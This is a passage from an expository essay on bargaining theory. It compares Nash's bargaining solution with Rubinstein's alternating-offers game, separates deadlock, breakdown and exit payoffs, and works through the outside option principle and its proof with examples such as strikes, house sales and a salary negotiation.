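# Outside Options and Disagreement Payoffs in Alternating-Offers Bargaining

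## The Nash solution and the alternating-offers game

Bargaining theory is about how parties share a gain that none of them can have without the others' consent. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, starts with the sale of a house. The owner would sell at any price above £50,000 and the buyer would pay up to £70,000, so both want a sale, but they disagree about where between those figures the price should be. Wage talks, coalition agreements and peace settlements have the same structure. Economists try to predict the terms from a few facts, such as how much each party minds waiting, who makes the offers, and what each would get without a deal.

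The last of these has proved awkward. Suppose two parties can share 100 if they agree on how to divide it. Without a deal, party 1 could get 40 on its own and party 2 would get nothing. Does the 40 raise party 1's share of the 100?

One standard answer is yes, because each party should first receive what it could get alone and the two should then split the rest equally. Party 1 then gets 70 (its 40 plus half of the remaining 60) and party 2 gets 30. The other is no, because the two would have settled on 50 each without the 40, and party 1 would not give up 50 to collect 40, so party 2 has no reason to offer it more to stay. In *An Outside Option Experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) compared these two answers and called the first a naive treatment that economists had often used.

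The first answer applies a bargaining solution that John Nash published in 1950. The second takes the alternating-offers game that Ariel Rubinstein solved in 1982 and lets a player leave the negotiation. Yildiz, in *Nash meets Rubinstein in final-offer arbitration*, calls Nash's solution and Rubinstein's game the two pillars of bargaining theory.

### Nash's solution

According to Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, most economists before Nash thought that the facts of a bargaining situation did not settle its outcome and that the rest depended on a vague "bargaining ability". Even John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, left the rest to psychology. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, removed the psychology by assuming that the two bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled, and fully informed about each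 other's preferences. He then wrote down conditions that any sensible outcome should meet and showed that only one outcome meets them. His approach does not describe who makes which offer when.

In the modern notation of Osborne's graduate lectures, *ECO2030* (2018), a bargaining problem is a pair (U, d). U is the set of payoff pairs that the two parties could reach by agreeing. The disagreement point d = (d₁, d₂) is the pair of payoffs they get if they do not agree. At least one point in U must be better than d for both parties, or they would have nothing to bargain about. The payoffs are utilities, numbers that represent how a party ranks outcomes and gambles over outcomes. U also includes the payoff pairs that lie between those of any two deals, because the parties could agree to choose between the deals by a gamble, such as a coin toss.

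There are four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the parties do not settle on one deal when another would be better for both.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from either side, the two get equal payoffs.
- Invariance: changing the units or the zero point of a party's utility scale does not change the deal.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some deals that the parties would not have chosen become unavailable, they still choose the same deal.

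Nash numbered only three of these axioms. The exception was invariance, which he introduced by remarking that a utility scale is arbitrary. This let him set both parties' utility from "no cooperation" at zero. He interpreted symmetry as equal bargaining skill. The fourth axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, needed more defence. He argued that two people who regard a certain deal as fair should be willing to rule out in advance some of the deals they would not have made anyway.

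Exactly one rule satisfies all four axioms. It selects the point (v₁, v₂) in U, at least as good as d for both parties, that makes the product

(v₁ − d₁)(v₂ − d₂)

as large as possible. The proof is short. Rescale the two utilities so that d sits at (0, 0) and the point with the largest product sits at (½, ½), where the product is ¼. Invariance permits this. No reachable pair of payoffs can now add up to more than 1, because if one did, a gamble that gave it a small probability and (½, ½) the rest would have a product above ¼. So U lies on or below the line v₁ + v₂ = 1, and one can draw a symmetric rectangle around it with one side along that line. If the whole rectangle were available, efficiency and symmetry would select (½, ½). Cutting the rectangle back to U removes only points that the parties would not have chosen, so by the fourth axiom (½, ½) remains the answer.

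In Nash's example, two people, Bill and Jack, can barter nine small possessions but have no money. The product of their gains is largest when Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives up a pen, a toy and a knife. In the utilities Nash assigned, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. This difference is not evidence of unfairness, since doubling Jack's utility scale would leave the trade unchanged. If the same numbers were sums of money and the two could pay each other, Bill would keep the ball, which is worth more to him than to Jack. The total gain would rise from 17 to 18, and a payment of 5 from Bill to Jack would leave each of them 9 better off.

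Money makes the general case just as simple. Let the total be T and let party 1 receive x, so that party 2 receives T − x. The product is (x − d₁)(T − x − d₂). Its two factors always add up to T − d₁ − d₂, which is the surplus, and two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. Each party therefore gets its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus:

party 1 gets d₁ + (T − d₁ − d₂)/2, and party 2 gets d₂ + (T − d₁ − d₂)/2.

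This is the split-the-difference rule. With T = 100, d₁ = 40 and d₂ = 0, it gives shares of 70 and 30, as in the first answer. The formula has no threshold, so every unit added to a party's disagreement payoff raises its share by half a unit. For example, if d₂ = 0, raising d₁ from 0 to 2 moves party 1's share from 50 to 51.

The rule depends on utility rising in proportion to money, at least over the sums at stake. If party 1 dislikes risk, it gets less. Suppose the parties are dividing 100, party 1's utility is the square root of the money it receives, party 2's utility is the money itself, and neither gets anything without a deal. The product of their utilities, √x(100 − x), is largest when party 1 receives x = 33⅓, so party 1 gets a third of the total instead of half.

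The first answer to the puzzle also assumes that the 40 is party 1's payoff at the disagreement point, which does not follow from the axioms. Nash described that point only as the expectation of no cooperation, and parties can fail to cooperate in more than one way.

### Rubinstein's game

Rubinstein described the talks themselves. He was not the first to do so: Ingolf Ståhl had already studied alternating offers, mainly in games with a final round, from which one can reason backwards. Rubinstein's game has no final round. Scale the total to 1, and the rules are these:

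1. Party 1 proposes a division.
2. Party 2 accepts or refuses. If it accepts, the division takes effect at once and the game is over.
3. If it refuses, a round passes and party 2 makes a proposal, which party 1 accepts or refuses.
4. The parties go on taking turns for as long as they like. Earlier offers bind nobody, and if they never agree, both get zero.

The loss of value from delay pushes the parties to agree. A unit received one round later is worth δ today, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.9, each refusal takes a tenth off the value of whatever a party eventually gets.

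*Binding Agreements I* (Ray, 2006) shows that these rules allow every division of the total if we require only a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither party could gain by changing its own. For example, party 2 could always demand 0.8 of the total and refuse anything less, while party 1 always offers 0.8 and insists on keeping 0.2. Neither can do better given the other's strategy.

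But party 2's threat to refuse is empty. Suppose party 1 offers 0.75 instead. If party 2 refuses, it can expect at most 0.8 a round later, which at δ = 0.9 is worth 0.72 today, so it would rather accept. The threat survives in a Nash equilibrium only because party 1 never tests it. Game theorists exclude empty threats by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each party's strategy is the best available to it from every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach.

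With this requirement, one can find the division from two conditions. Let x be party 1's share when party 1 proposes, and y its share when party 2 proposes. A proposer has no reason to offer more than the other party needs in order to accept, and an offer of less would meet a refusal. So each proposer makes the other exactly indifferent between accepting now and waiting a round to make its own proposal:

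- party 2 is indifferent when 1 − x = δ(1 − y);
- party 1 is indifferent when y = δx.

Substituting the second condition into the first gives 1 − x = δ − δ²x, or x(1 − δ²) = 1 − δ, and therefore

x = 1/(1 + δ).

The responder gets the remainder, δ/(1 + δ). At δ = 0.9, the proposer gets about 0.526 and the responder about 0.474. The responder could refuse and become the proposer, but 0.526 a round later is worth 0.9 × 0.526 = 0.474 today, the same as the current offer. So it accepts the first offer, and the talks end.

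Showing that no other division will do takes a separate argument, which Avner Shaked and John Sutton put in its simplest form. A proposer cannot get more than 1, so a responder who refuses can expect at most 0.9 in today's value and will accept anything above that. A proposer can therefore always secure 0.1. But then a responder can always secure 0.1 a round later, worth 0.09 now, so no proposer can get more than 0.91. This lower maximum raises the minimum to 1 − 0.9 × 0.91 = 0.181, which in turn lowers the maximum to about 0.837. Repeating these steps makes the minimum and maximum converge to 0.526.

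The proposer has a small advantage because the responder loses value by waiting a round, and this advantage shrinks as rounds get shorter. If δ is 0.9 for a month-long round, it is about 0.9965 for a day-long round, and the first proposer's share falls from 0.526 to 0.501. As the length of a round approaches zero, δ approaches 1 and both shares approach one half.

This equal split depends largely on the parties taking turns making offers. In Osborne and Rubinstein's textbook *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (2023), a party that makes all the offers gets the entire total, however patient the other party is. In another version in the textbook, with a fixed last round and no discounting, the party that makes the last proposal gets the entire total.

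### Patience

The two parties need not be equally patient. With separate discount factors δ₁ and δ₂, the indifference conditions become y = δ₁x and 1 − x = δ₂(1 − y), and party 1's share as first proposer is

x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

To see what happens when offers are rapid, let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be the parties' discount rates, the rates at which future gains lose value to them per unit of time. For a very short round of length Δ, 1 − δ₂ is approximately ρ₂Δ and 1 − δ₁δ₂ is approximately (ρ₁ + ρ₂)Δ. The Δ cancels, and in the limit

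party 1 gets ρ₂/(ρ₁ + ρ₂), and party 2 gets ρ₁/(ρ₁ + ρ₂).

Each party's share is proportional to the other's discount rate. If party 1 discounts the future at 5 per cent a year and party 2 at 10 per cent, party 1 gets two thirds. It would also get two thirds if the rates were 0.5 and 1 per cent, although neither party would then mind delay much. Only the ratio of the rates affects the split, so when both parties are patient, a small difference between their rates can leave the less patient one with a much smaller share.

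"Patience" here covers anything that makes waiting easier. A union with a large strike fund can hold out longer, and so can a firm with full warehouses. Muthoo gives the example of Margaret Thatcher, who had Britain's Coal Board build up a year's stock of coal before the confrontation with the miners' union.

The outcome depends on the form of the cost of delay as well as its size. Discounting reduces a party's payoff by a fraction. Rubinstein also solved the game for parties who each pay a fixed sum per round, and the result is far more lopsided. According to the survey by Binmore and colleagues, if party 1 proposes first, it takes everything when its cost is lower than party 2's, but gets only an amount equal to party 2's cost of one round when its cost is higher. This version seems less plausible as a general account of bargaining, but it is a reason not to assume that any cost of delay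 would produce an equal split.

### What the solution depends on

The parties in Rubinstein's model agree at once because they know everything relevant about each other, including how patient the other is. This makes strikes and wars hard to explain, so economists usually account for them by assuming that the parties lack some of this information. A patient party may then have no way to prove its patience except by delaying agreement.

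The alternating-offers game has only two players. Ray goes through an argument, due to Maria Herrero and Shaked, that the subgame-perfect equilibrium is not unique with three or more. With three players, a wide range of outcomes, some of them wasteful, can occur in subgame-perfect equilibrium if the discount factor is above one half.

Neither party in the game can make a binding commitment. If party 1 could irrevocably commit to accepting no less than 0.8, party 2 could do no better than accept the remaining 0.2, but party 2 might commit first, so the outcome would again be open. Binmore and colleagues leave such moves out because, following Thomas Schelling, they doubt that bargainers can often make genuine commitments. They also point to a more technical weakness, which is that any division can be an equilibrium if the parties can divide a dollar only into whole cents and δ is above 0.99.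 They do not think this matters for most applications, and that seems right where the sums are large and finely divisible.

The model assumes that the parties care only about their own shares, which is not true of many people. In the simplest bargaining game, one party makes a single offer and the other accepts or rejects it. The subgame-perfect proposal is to keep everything. Osborne and Rubinstein asked about 19,000 students to imagine dividing $100 in this way. About half proposed an equal split, and only about 11 per cent offered the other person $0 or $1. The money was imaginary, but they also cite many experiments with the same result. They explain it by saying that people value fairness and resent low offers. If so, the prediction fails more because of the assumed preferences than because of subgame perfection.

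The game assumes that an accepted division takes effect immediately and that neither party can take its share and then reopen negotiations. This assumption is harmless for a house sale under a working legal system, but it is much stronger for two states with no court to enforce their agreement.

Finally, Rubinstein's game assumes that the parties receive nothing while they talk, that no accident cuts the talks short, and that neither party can leave for something better. When both are equally patient and offers are rapid, his game gives the same equal split as Nash's solution with a disagreement point of zero. The two theories start to conflict when party 1 can get 40 without an agreement. To include that 40 in the game, we have to specify whether party 1 would receive it during the talks, after an accident has ended them, or only by walking out.

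## Deadlock, breakdown and exit: three ways of not agreeing

Nash's solution needs a single pair of disagreement payoffs, but parties can fail to agree in several ways, which may leave them with very different payoffs. Binmore and colleagues separate three:

- Deadlock: the talks go on without agreement. What a party gets in the meantime is its deadlock payoff, which economists also call an inside option.
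- Breakdown: an event that neither party chose ends the talks. What a party gets then is its breakdown payoff.
- Exit: one party leaves for good at a moment it chooses, and both look for the best alternative elsewhere. What a party gets by leaving is its outside option.

One assumption is that each party does worst in deadlock, better after a breakdown and best after an exit. Exit is plausibly better than breakdown because a party that leaves by choice can arrange its alternative first. But deadlock need not be so bad. For example, a homeowner in no hurry to sell can live comfortably in the house while the talks continue.

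### A strike, a house and a marriage

Suppose a firm and its workers produce 100 a day and are bargaining over how much of it goes to wages. If the workers strike, they can earn a total of 20 a day from casual jobs, and the firm earns nothing. Permanent jobs elsewhere would pay them a total of 40 a day, but they would have to give up their old jobs to take them. The 20 is a deadlock payoff, and the 40 is an outside option. A breakdown might occur if the firm's bank called in its loans during the strike.

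According to Binmore and colleagues, the disagreement payoffs in a strike should be what each side receives per day while the strike lasts. The split-the-difference rule then gives the workers 60, which is their 20 plus half of the remaining 80. An economist who used the 40 instead would predict 70.

The alternating-offers game explains why the 20 counts. Scale the daily total to 1 and let g be the workers' income per round during the strike, so that g = 0.2. Let x be their share when they propose and y their share when the firm proposes. If they refuse y, they get g for one round and x in every round after that. The firm gets nothing for a round if it refuses. With the discount factor δ, the indifference conditions are:

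- for the workers, y = (1 − δ)g + δx;
- for the firm, 1 − x = δ(1 − y).

Together they give x = (1 + δg)/(1 + δ). As rounds get shorter and δ approaches 1, this approaches (1 + g)/2, which is g plus half of what remains, or 0.6 in the example. The workers collect g each round they hold out, so they lose less by refusing when g is higher, but they cannot collect the 40 while holding out.

Wickelgren (2004), in *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics*, illustrates the same distinction with the sale of a house. The benefit of living in the house is an inside option because the seller can enjoy it while she bargains. An offer from another buyer is an outside option because she can accept it only by ending the talks with the first buyer.

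Muthoo's example of a house sale, in which the seller will accept no less than £50,000 and the buyer will pay no more than £70,000, shows why outside options must be distinguished from disagreement payoffs. Suppose staying put is worth £50,000 to the seller, because she values living in the house at £2,500 a year and discounts the future at 5 per cent. If the buyer is equally patient, the price will be about £60,000. If a rival then offers £55,000, this outside option has no effect on the price, because the seller has no reason to leave a £60,000 deal for £55,000. Treating the offer as her disagreement payoff would raise the predicted price to £62,500. If the rival offered £65,000, the first buyer would have to match it. The negotiations could also break down because of a fire, or because the buyer's bank withdrew the mortgage.

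The practical test is whether a party can use its alternative and still make a deal afterwards. Wickelgren applies this test to court orders that require a party to carry out its contract. In one example, loosely based on an Oklahoma case, a mining company has promised to put the topsoil back on a farmer's land. The work would cost the company $30,000 but is worth only $8,000 to the farmer, so both would gain if the company paid the farmer an amount in between to drop the demand. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Kristin Madison had applied the split-the-difference rule to this example and got a payment of $19,000, which is the farmer's $8,000 plus half of the $22,000 the two would save.

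Wickelgren's answer is $8,000. Enforcing the promise is an outside option because there is nothing left to bargain over once the soil is back. The company spends nothing while the talks continue, and once it has offered $8,000, the farmer gains nothing by enforcing the promise, so the company has no reason to raise its offer.

A court order that makes a customer keep buying coal gives the supplier an inside option when the two negotiate an end to the contract. The supplier earns its profit every month while they negotiate, so it can get a larger payment for releasing the customer.

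The $8,000 figure holds only if the company knows what the soil is worth to the farmer, the farmer cannot enforce the order before the company has had a chance to respond, and delay does not hurt the company. If the company had to stop mining until the dispute was over, deadlock would hurt it and the farmer could expect more.

Marriage is harder to classify. A couple who disagree about money or housework can quarrel for months while living together, which is deadlock, or one of them can decide to divorce, which is exit. But a marriage can also end without either spouse planning it. Muthoo (2009), in *Risk of Breakdown*, mentions that people may get fed up as negotiations drag on and walk out at an unpredictable time. Economists can model this as a random breakdown even though one of the parties causes it. So a divorce may count as an exit or as a breakdown, depending on whether a spouse chose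 it as the better alternative or lost patience.

This affects the divorce-threat model, a common model of families that sets the disagreement point at life after divorce. Pollak (2005), in *Bargaining Power in Marriage*, argues that a wife's bargaining power depends on the wage she could earn rather than on her current earnings, since a wife who does no paid work while married might take a job after a divorce. The argument seems right about life after divorce. But if divorce is purely an exit, a higher potential wage does not improve her position in the marriage until divorce becomes better for her than the marriage as it stands. Her potential wage would matter sooner if she would take a job during a long quarrel, or if quarrels sometimes ended in a divorce that neither spouse had intended.

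### Impatience and the risk of breakdown

In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) worked out how two of these possibilities relate to Nash's solution by studying two versions of the alternating-offers game. In one, impatience pushes the parties to agree, as in Rubinstein's original game. In the other, they do not mind waiting, but every refusal risks ending the talks for good.

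Let p be the probability of a breakdown after a refusal, and let b₁ and b₂ be the breakdown payoffs. Scale the total to 1 again, with x as party 1's share when it proposes and y as its share when party 2 proposes. A party that refuses gets its breakdown payoff with probability p and otherwise makes the next proposal. The indifference conditions, written as gains over the breakdown payoffs, are:

- for party 1, y − b₁ = (1 − p)(x − b₁);
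- for party 2, (1 − x) − b₂ = (1 − p)((1 − y) − b₂).

These are Rubinstein's conditions with 1 − p in place of the discount factor and payoffs measured from b₁ and b₂ instead of zero. So the proposer gets its breakdown payoff plus a fraction 1/(2 − p) of the surplus, and this fraction approaches one half as p approaches zero.

Suppose that party 1 would get 0.7 after a breakdown and party 2 would get 0.1, so the surplus is 0.2. If p is 0.1, party 1 gets about 0.805 when it proposes and about 0.795 when party 2 does. As p falls towards zero, both figures approach 0.80, party 1's share in Nash's solution when the disagreement point is (0.7, 0.1).

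The breakdown payoffs keep their full effect even when a breakdown is almost impossible, because the parties in this version have nothing else to fear from a refusal. If they were about to settle on 0.50 each, a breakdown would leave party 1 better off by 0.20 and party 2 worse off by 0.40, so party 1 would refuse, however small the chance of a breakdown. At 0.80 and 0.20, each would lose 0.10 in a breakdown. A smaller p reduces both parties' expected losses in the same proportion, so the losses remain equal at this split.

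The result does not depend on utility being proportional to money. In general, the responder's gain is 1 − p times what the responder would gain as proposer, so the product of the two parties' gains is the same whoever proposes. The two proposals lie on either side of the point where this product is largest, and both approach it as p shrinks.

In the version with impatience, the limit is also a Nash solution, but the disagreement point is permanent deadlock. If both parties get nothing from deadlock and are equally patient, each gets 0.50. The payoffs of 0.7 and 0.1 have no effect, because the talks never break down in this version.

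The utilities also differ between the two versions. They represent attitudes to risk, as Nash intended, when the parties fear a breakdown, and attitudes to time when the parties dislike delay. A party's risk aversion, which lowered its share in Nash's solution, is therefore a reason to expect a worse deal only if the talks involve some risk.

### Combining the two

In most negotiations the parties dislike delay and also face some risk of breakdown. The survey by Binmore and colleagues includes a formula for this case. It uses three quantities:

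- λ is the breakdown rate, the chance per unit of time that an outside event ends the talks. If λ is 0.05 a year, a breakdown would take 20 years to arrive on average.
- bᵢ is party i's breakdown payoff.
- ρᵢ is party i's discount rate.

To find the disagreement payoff, suppose that both parties refuse every offer. They then get nothing until a breakdown occurs, and party i gets bᵢ when it does. The value of this prospect today is

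dᵢ = λbᵢ/(λ + ρᵢ).

The fraction λ/(λ + ρᵢ) is the value today of one unit that party i will receive when breakdown happens. It is close to 1 if breakdown is likely to come before discounting reduces the unit's value much, and close to 0 if party i discounts the future so heavily that the unit is worth little today.

When both parties have the same discount rate and offers are rapid, they divide the surplus equally. With breakdown payoffs of 0.7 and 0.1, the formula gives these results:

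| | Disagreement payoffs | Surplus | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatience alone (λ = 0) | 0 and 0 | 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| Equal rates (λ = ρ) | 0.35 and 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.65 and 0.35 |
| Breakdown rate nine times the discount rate (λ = 9ρ) | 0.63 and 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.77 and 0.23 |
| Breakdown risk alone (ρ = 0) | 0.70 and 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 and 0.20 |

λ and ρ affect the shares only through their ratio. The shares are the same when the breakdown rate and the discount rate are both 5 per cent a year as when both are 50 per cent. In both cases the parties agree at once, so breakdown never happens.

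If their discount rates differ, the parties divide the surplus in proportion to 1/(λ + ρ₁) and 1/(λ + ρ₂), which the survey calls their bargaining powers. Without breakdown risk, these reduce to 1/ρ₁ and 1/ρ₂, and discount rates of 5 and 10 per cent again give the more patient party two-thirds of the surplus. The risk of breakdown is the same for both parties, so it makes the difference in patience less important. The more patient party's share falls to 57 per cent if λ is 10 per cent a year and to 51 per cent if it is 100 per cent. When the breakdown risk is much larger than both discount rates, the disagreement point is close to (b₁, b₂) and the bargaining powers are nearly equal. Binmore and colleagues consider this case the closest to what Nash originally had in mind.

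The formula leaves out exit, so the example works only if party 1 cannot get the 0.7 by leaving. Party 1 might have a contract that compensates it if a regulator cancels the joint project but pays nothing if it quits. If it could get 0.7 by leaving, it would never accept 0.50 or 0.65, and its share in the first two rows of the table would rise to exactly 0.70. The last two rows would not change, because party 1 already gets more than 0.70 there.

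In the earlier example, two parties share 100 if they agree, and party 1 could get 40 on its own. If party 1 receives the 40 during deadlock, it gets 70 of the 100. If it can get the 40 only by leaving, it gets 50, the same as without the 40. If it would receive the 40 after a breakdown, its share is between 50 and 70, depending on how likely a breakdown is compared with how impatient the parties are. When the breakdown rate λ equals the discount rate ρ, its disagreement payoff is 20 and its share is 60.

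### Where economists put the disagreement point

Applied economists often do not consider which kind of disagreement they are modelling. In *Bargaining with Outside Options*, Binmore and Eguia (2017) complain that economists who study wages routinely set the disagreement point to what the two sides would get if one of them walked away for good. Binmore and Eguia call this pair of payoffs the "breakdown point", although they mean a deliberate exit. In their view, the disagreement point should be the deadlock payoffs. The outside options only rule out deals that would give a party less than it could get by leaving.

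The complaint is old. The 1989 survey described the practice as commonplace in models of wage negotiations, and Wickelgren found it among legal scholars in 2004. The practice does no harm when deadlock and exit give the same payoffs, as they might for two traders who get nothing unless they trade with each other. In the strike example, however, it changes the predicted wage from 60 to 70.

Binmore and Eguia accept the usual practice of using the outside options as the disagreement point in one case, when both parties make a single final demand at the same time. If the demands add up to no more than the total available, each party gets what it demanded. Otherwise the talks end for good and both parties take their outside options. Nash studied this demand game in the early 1950s. Deadlock cannot occur in it, so the outside options are the only payoffs that could serve as the disagreement point.

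The demand game does not by itself lead to an equal division of the surplus. If the total is 100 and party 1 has an outside option of 40, demands of 70 and 30 are a Nash equilibrium, but so are demands of 60 and 40 or 90 and 10. Nash narrowed these down by assuming that the parties are slightly unsure how large the total is. A party that raises its demand by one unit then gains one unit if the demands still fit within the total, but slightly increases the chance that they don't, in which case it loses its entire gain over its outside option. The extra risk is the same whichever party raises its demand, so both must gain equally over their outside options for neither to want to change its demand. As the uncertainty disappears, the demands approach 70 and 30.

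Wage talks rarely work like this. A union that announces its final demand can still listen to a counter-offer the next morning, and Binmore and Eguia ask what would stop the employer from making one before anybody has left. They think the alternating-offers game is so obviously a better fit for wage bargaining that they are surprised the older practice has survived. They advise economists to keep Nash's formula, which is much easier to use than a full model of the talks, but to use a model such as Rubinstein's to decide which numbers to put into it.

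The argument is convincing for talks that can safely go on for a long time, but Binmore and Eguia's simple version leaves out accidental breakdowns, which may matter a lot in practice. Suppose the strike could bankrupt the firm, after which the workers would take the permanent jobs at 40 and the firm's owners would get nothing. The workers' disagreement payoff is then an average of the 20 they earn during the strike, with weight ρ/(λ + ρ), and the 40 they would earn afterwards, with weight λ/(λ + ρ). If the risk of bankruptcy, λ, is one in a thousand each day, it is about seven times a discount rate, ρ, of 5 per cent a year (about 0.014 per cent a day), and the workers get about 69. If both sides discounted at 50 per cent a year, perhaps because they were short of cash, the workers would get about 64. The older practice can therefore come close to the right wage when the talks are fragile,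 but this is because the workers might be forced into the other jobs, not because they could choose to take them.

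## The outside option principle and its proof

Muthoo (2009), in *Outside Options*, considers a university negotiating a salary with an economist who has a fixed job offer from a similar university. The economist will take the job only if it pays at least the rival salary, but common sense alone is not enough to tell whether she will get exactly that amount or more.

Suppose that her work is worth 100 a year to the first university, which gets nothing if it fails to hire her, and that the two sides are equally patient. If she had no other offer, they would settle on 50. According to the outside option principle, a rival offer of 40 leaves her salary at 50, while a rival offer of 70 raises it only to 70.

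An outside option changes the deal only if it is worth more than the share its holder would get without it. Such an option is called binding, and its holder gets exactly its value. The principle applies to an exit that the holder chooses and cannot reverse. It assumes that both parties know what the option is worth and that a party can leave only after refusing the other's offer. Other rules about who may leave, and when, can change the result.

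### Where the principle came from

Economists worked out the principle in the mid-1980s, soon after Rubinstein solved his game. In *Involuntary Unemployment as a Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Shaked and Sutton (1984) studied a firm that bargains with a worker while others are unemployed. The firm can switch to another worker, with some friction, and its gain from switching depends on the bargain it would then strike with that worker.

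Later versions simplified this by giving a fixed payoff to the party that leaves. Abreu and Manea (2025), in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, list Ken Binmore (1985), John Sutton (1986) and an experiment by Binmore and colleagues (1989) among the early treatments of this kind. Sutton's article is an introduction to the field that also contains a simpler proof of Rubinstein's result. Rasmusen (2001), in reading notes on Rubinstein's article, recommends that proof and remarks that an option to exit has a "peculiarly different effect" from a conventional threat point.

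That difference helps to explain why the principle became well known. According to Cunyat (1998), in *Strategic Negotiations and Outside Options*, the older theory held that any outside option automatically added to its holder's bargaining power. Cunyat also reports that after 1989 most economists thought the principle had settled the matter and largely stopped discussing outside options. That conclusion was premature because the principle depends on the rules of the game more than they realised, though the proof is sound for the game they had in mind.

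### The proof

The game is Rubinstein's, except that a party that has just refused an offer may leave instead of waiting to make its own proposal. If it leaves, the talks end and each party gets its outside option at once. The parties are dividing a total of 1, and both have the discount factor δ. To keep the algebra short, suppose for now that party 1's outside option is worth e and party 2's is worth 0.

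After refusing an offer, party 1 can either wait a round and make a proposal, which is worth δ times the share it will get then, or leave, which is worth e. Refusing is therefore worth the larger of these two amounts. In Rubinstein's original game, refusing is worth only the first amount, and this difference is the only change the proof needs.

The proof must allow for more than one equilibrium. Following Shaked and Sutton's method, let H and L be the highest and lowest shares that party 1 gets in any subgame-perfect equilibrium when it proposes first. The proof aims to show that H and L are equal. Below, max(a, b) means the larger of a and b.

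1. Suppose party 2 is proposing. If party 1 refuses, it can get at most max(δH, e), so it will accept any offer above that. Party 2 can therefore be sure of keeping at least 1 − max(δH, e).
2. Party 1 can also be sure of getting at least max(δL, e) by refusing, so it will not accept less. Party 2 can therefore keep at most 1 − max(δL, e).
3. Now suppose party 1 is proposing. Party 2 can refuse and become the proposer a round later, when step 1 guarantees it a minimum. In today's value this minimum is δ(1 − max(δH, e)). Party 1 can get no more than the remainder, so H ≤ 1 − δ(1 − max(δH, e)).
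4. By step 2, party 2 can get at most δ(1 − max(δL, e)) by refusing, so it will accept any offer above that. Party 1 can therefore be sure of the remainder, so L ≥ 1 − δ(1 − max(δL, e)).

The right-hand sides of the last two inequalities are F(H) and F(L), where F(z) = 1 − δ(1 − max(δz, e)). When z rises by one unit, F(z) rises by at most δ² < 1, so z and F(z) are equal at only one value, x. Below x, z is smaller than F(z), and above x it is larger. By Step 3, H ≤ F(H), so H ≤ x. By Step 4, L ≥ F(L), so L ≥ x. The lowest share L cannot exceed the highest share H, so both equal x.

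It remains to solve x = 1 − δ(1 − max(δx, e)). The answer depends on which of δx and e is larger:

- If e is no more than δ/(1 + δ), then δx is at least as large as e, and x = 1/(1 + δ). This is Rubinstein's division. Party 1 gets δ/(1 + δ) when party 2 proposes, just as it would with no outside option.
- If e is more than δ/(1 + δ), then e is larger than δx, and x = 1 − δ(1 − e). When party 2 proposes, party 1 gets e.

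The threshold δ/(1 + δ) is the share that a responder gets in Rubinstein's game. At δ = 0.9 it is 0.474, so an outside option of 0.40 has no effect on either party's offers. An outside option of 0.70 gives party 1 exactly 0.70 when party 2 proposes. When party 1 proposes, it gets 0.73, because party 2 would have to wait a round for its 0.30, which is worth 0.27 today. The extra 0.03 shrinks toward zero as rounds get shorter. If δ = 0.9 describes a month-long round, the extra share is about 0.001 with day-long rounds. The "exactly" in the principle therefore holds for a responder in every case, but for a proposer only when offers are rapid.

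Nobody leaves in this equilibrium, even when the option is binding. Party 2 offers 0.70 because it knows that party 1 would refuse 0.69 and leave for 0.70. Party 1 would prefer leaving to waiting a round for 0.73, which is worth only 0.657 today.

### Two outside options and unequal patience

The survey by Binmore and colleagues states the result for a game in which both parties have outside options, e₁ and e₂. If e₁ + e₂ is less than 2δ/(1 + δ), there is a single subgame-perfect equilibrium, and neither party leaves. With party 1 proposing first, its share is:

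- 1/(1 + δ) if neither option is above δ/(1 + δ);
- 1 − e₂ if party 2's option is above δ/(1 + δ);
- 1 − δ(1 − e₁) if party 1's option is above δ/(1 + δ).

The limit on e₁ + e₂ is twice the threshold, so the two options cannot both exceed it. At δ = 0.9 the limit is 0.947. As offers become more rapid, the limit approaches 1, and the condition comes to require only that the parties can get more together than apart. If their options add up to more than the total, no division can satisfy both, so they separate.

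The threshold is close to one half only because the parties are equally patient. Osborne gives the result for parties with separate discount factors, where an outside option matters if it exceeds what its holder would otherwise get as a responder. Suppose offers are rapid and the parties discount the future at 5 and 10 per cent a year. The more patient party would get two-thirds of the total anyway, so an outside option of 0.60 does not change its share. The less patient party would get only a third, so an option of 0.40 raises its share to 0.40.

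In the extreme case of a single round, party 1 makes the only offer. Party 2 would get nothing without an outside option, so any option worth more than zero is binding, and party 2 gets the option's full value. An outside option that is useless to a party in a strong bargaining position can therefore be very useful to a party in a weak one.

### Why the other party can ignore a weaker option

The principle rests on the idea that a party's threat to leave is not credible if it would get less by leaving than by staying. In the example where two parties share 100 and party 1 could get 40 on its own, the split-the-difference rule gives party 1 a share of 70. Suppose party 1 demands 70 and threatens to leave if party 2 refuses.

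Let δ be 0.9, and suppose that party 1 could expect 70 whenever it made the proposal. Party 2 can accept the remaining 30, or it can refuse and offer party 1 63 a round later. Party 1 would accept that offer, because waiting another round for 70 would also be worth 63 to it. Party 2 would keep 37, which is worth 33.3 today, so it does better by refusing than by accepting 30. Party 1 will not carry out its threat to leave, because 63 a round later is worth 56.7 today and leaving would bring only 40.

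A share of 70 cannot last, because party 2 is more willing to wait. If agreement is delayed by a round, party 1 loses a tenth of 70, while party 2 loses only a tenth of 30. The same reasoning rules out any demand above 52.6, the proposer's share in Rubinstein's game. The outside option of 40 is used only to check that party 1 would rather stay.

The same test gives a different result when party 1's outside option is 70. Suppose party 1 demands 73. If party 2 refuses, it must offer party 1 at least 70 in the next round, because party 1 would otherwise leave. Party 2 would then keep at most 30, which is worth 27 today. It also gets 27 by accepting now, so it has no reason to refuse.

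Many people will still feel that a better alternative must make a party bolder. The economist with a rival offer of 40 has less to lose if talks fail than one with no offer, so it seems natural that she should hold out for more.

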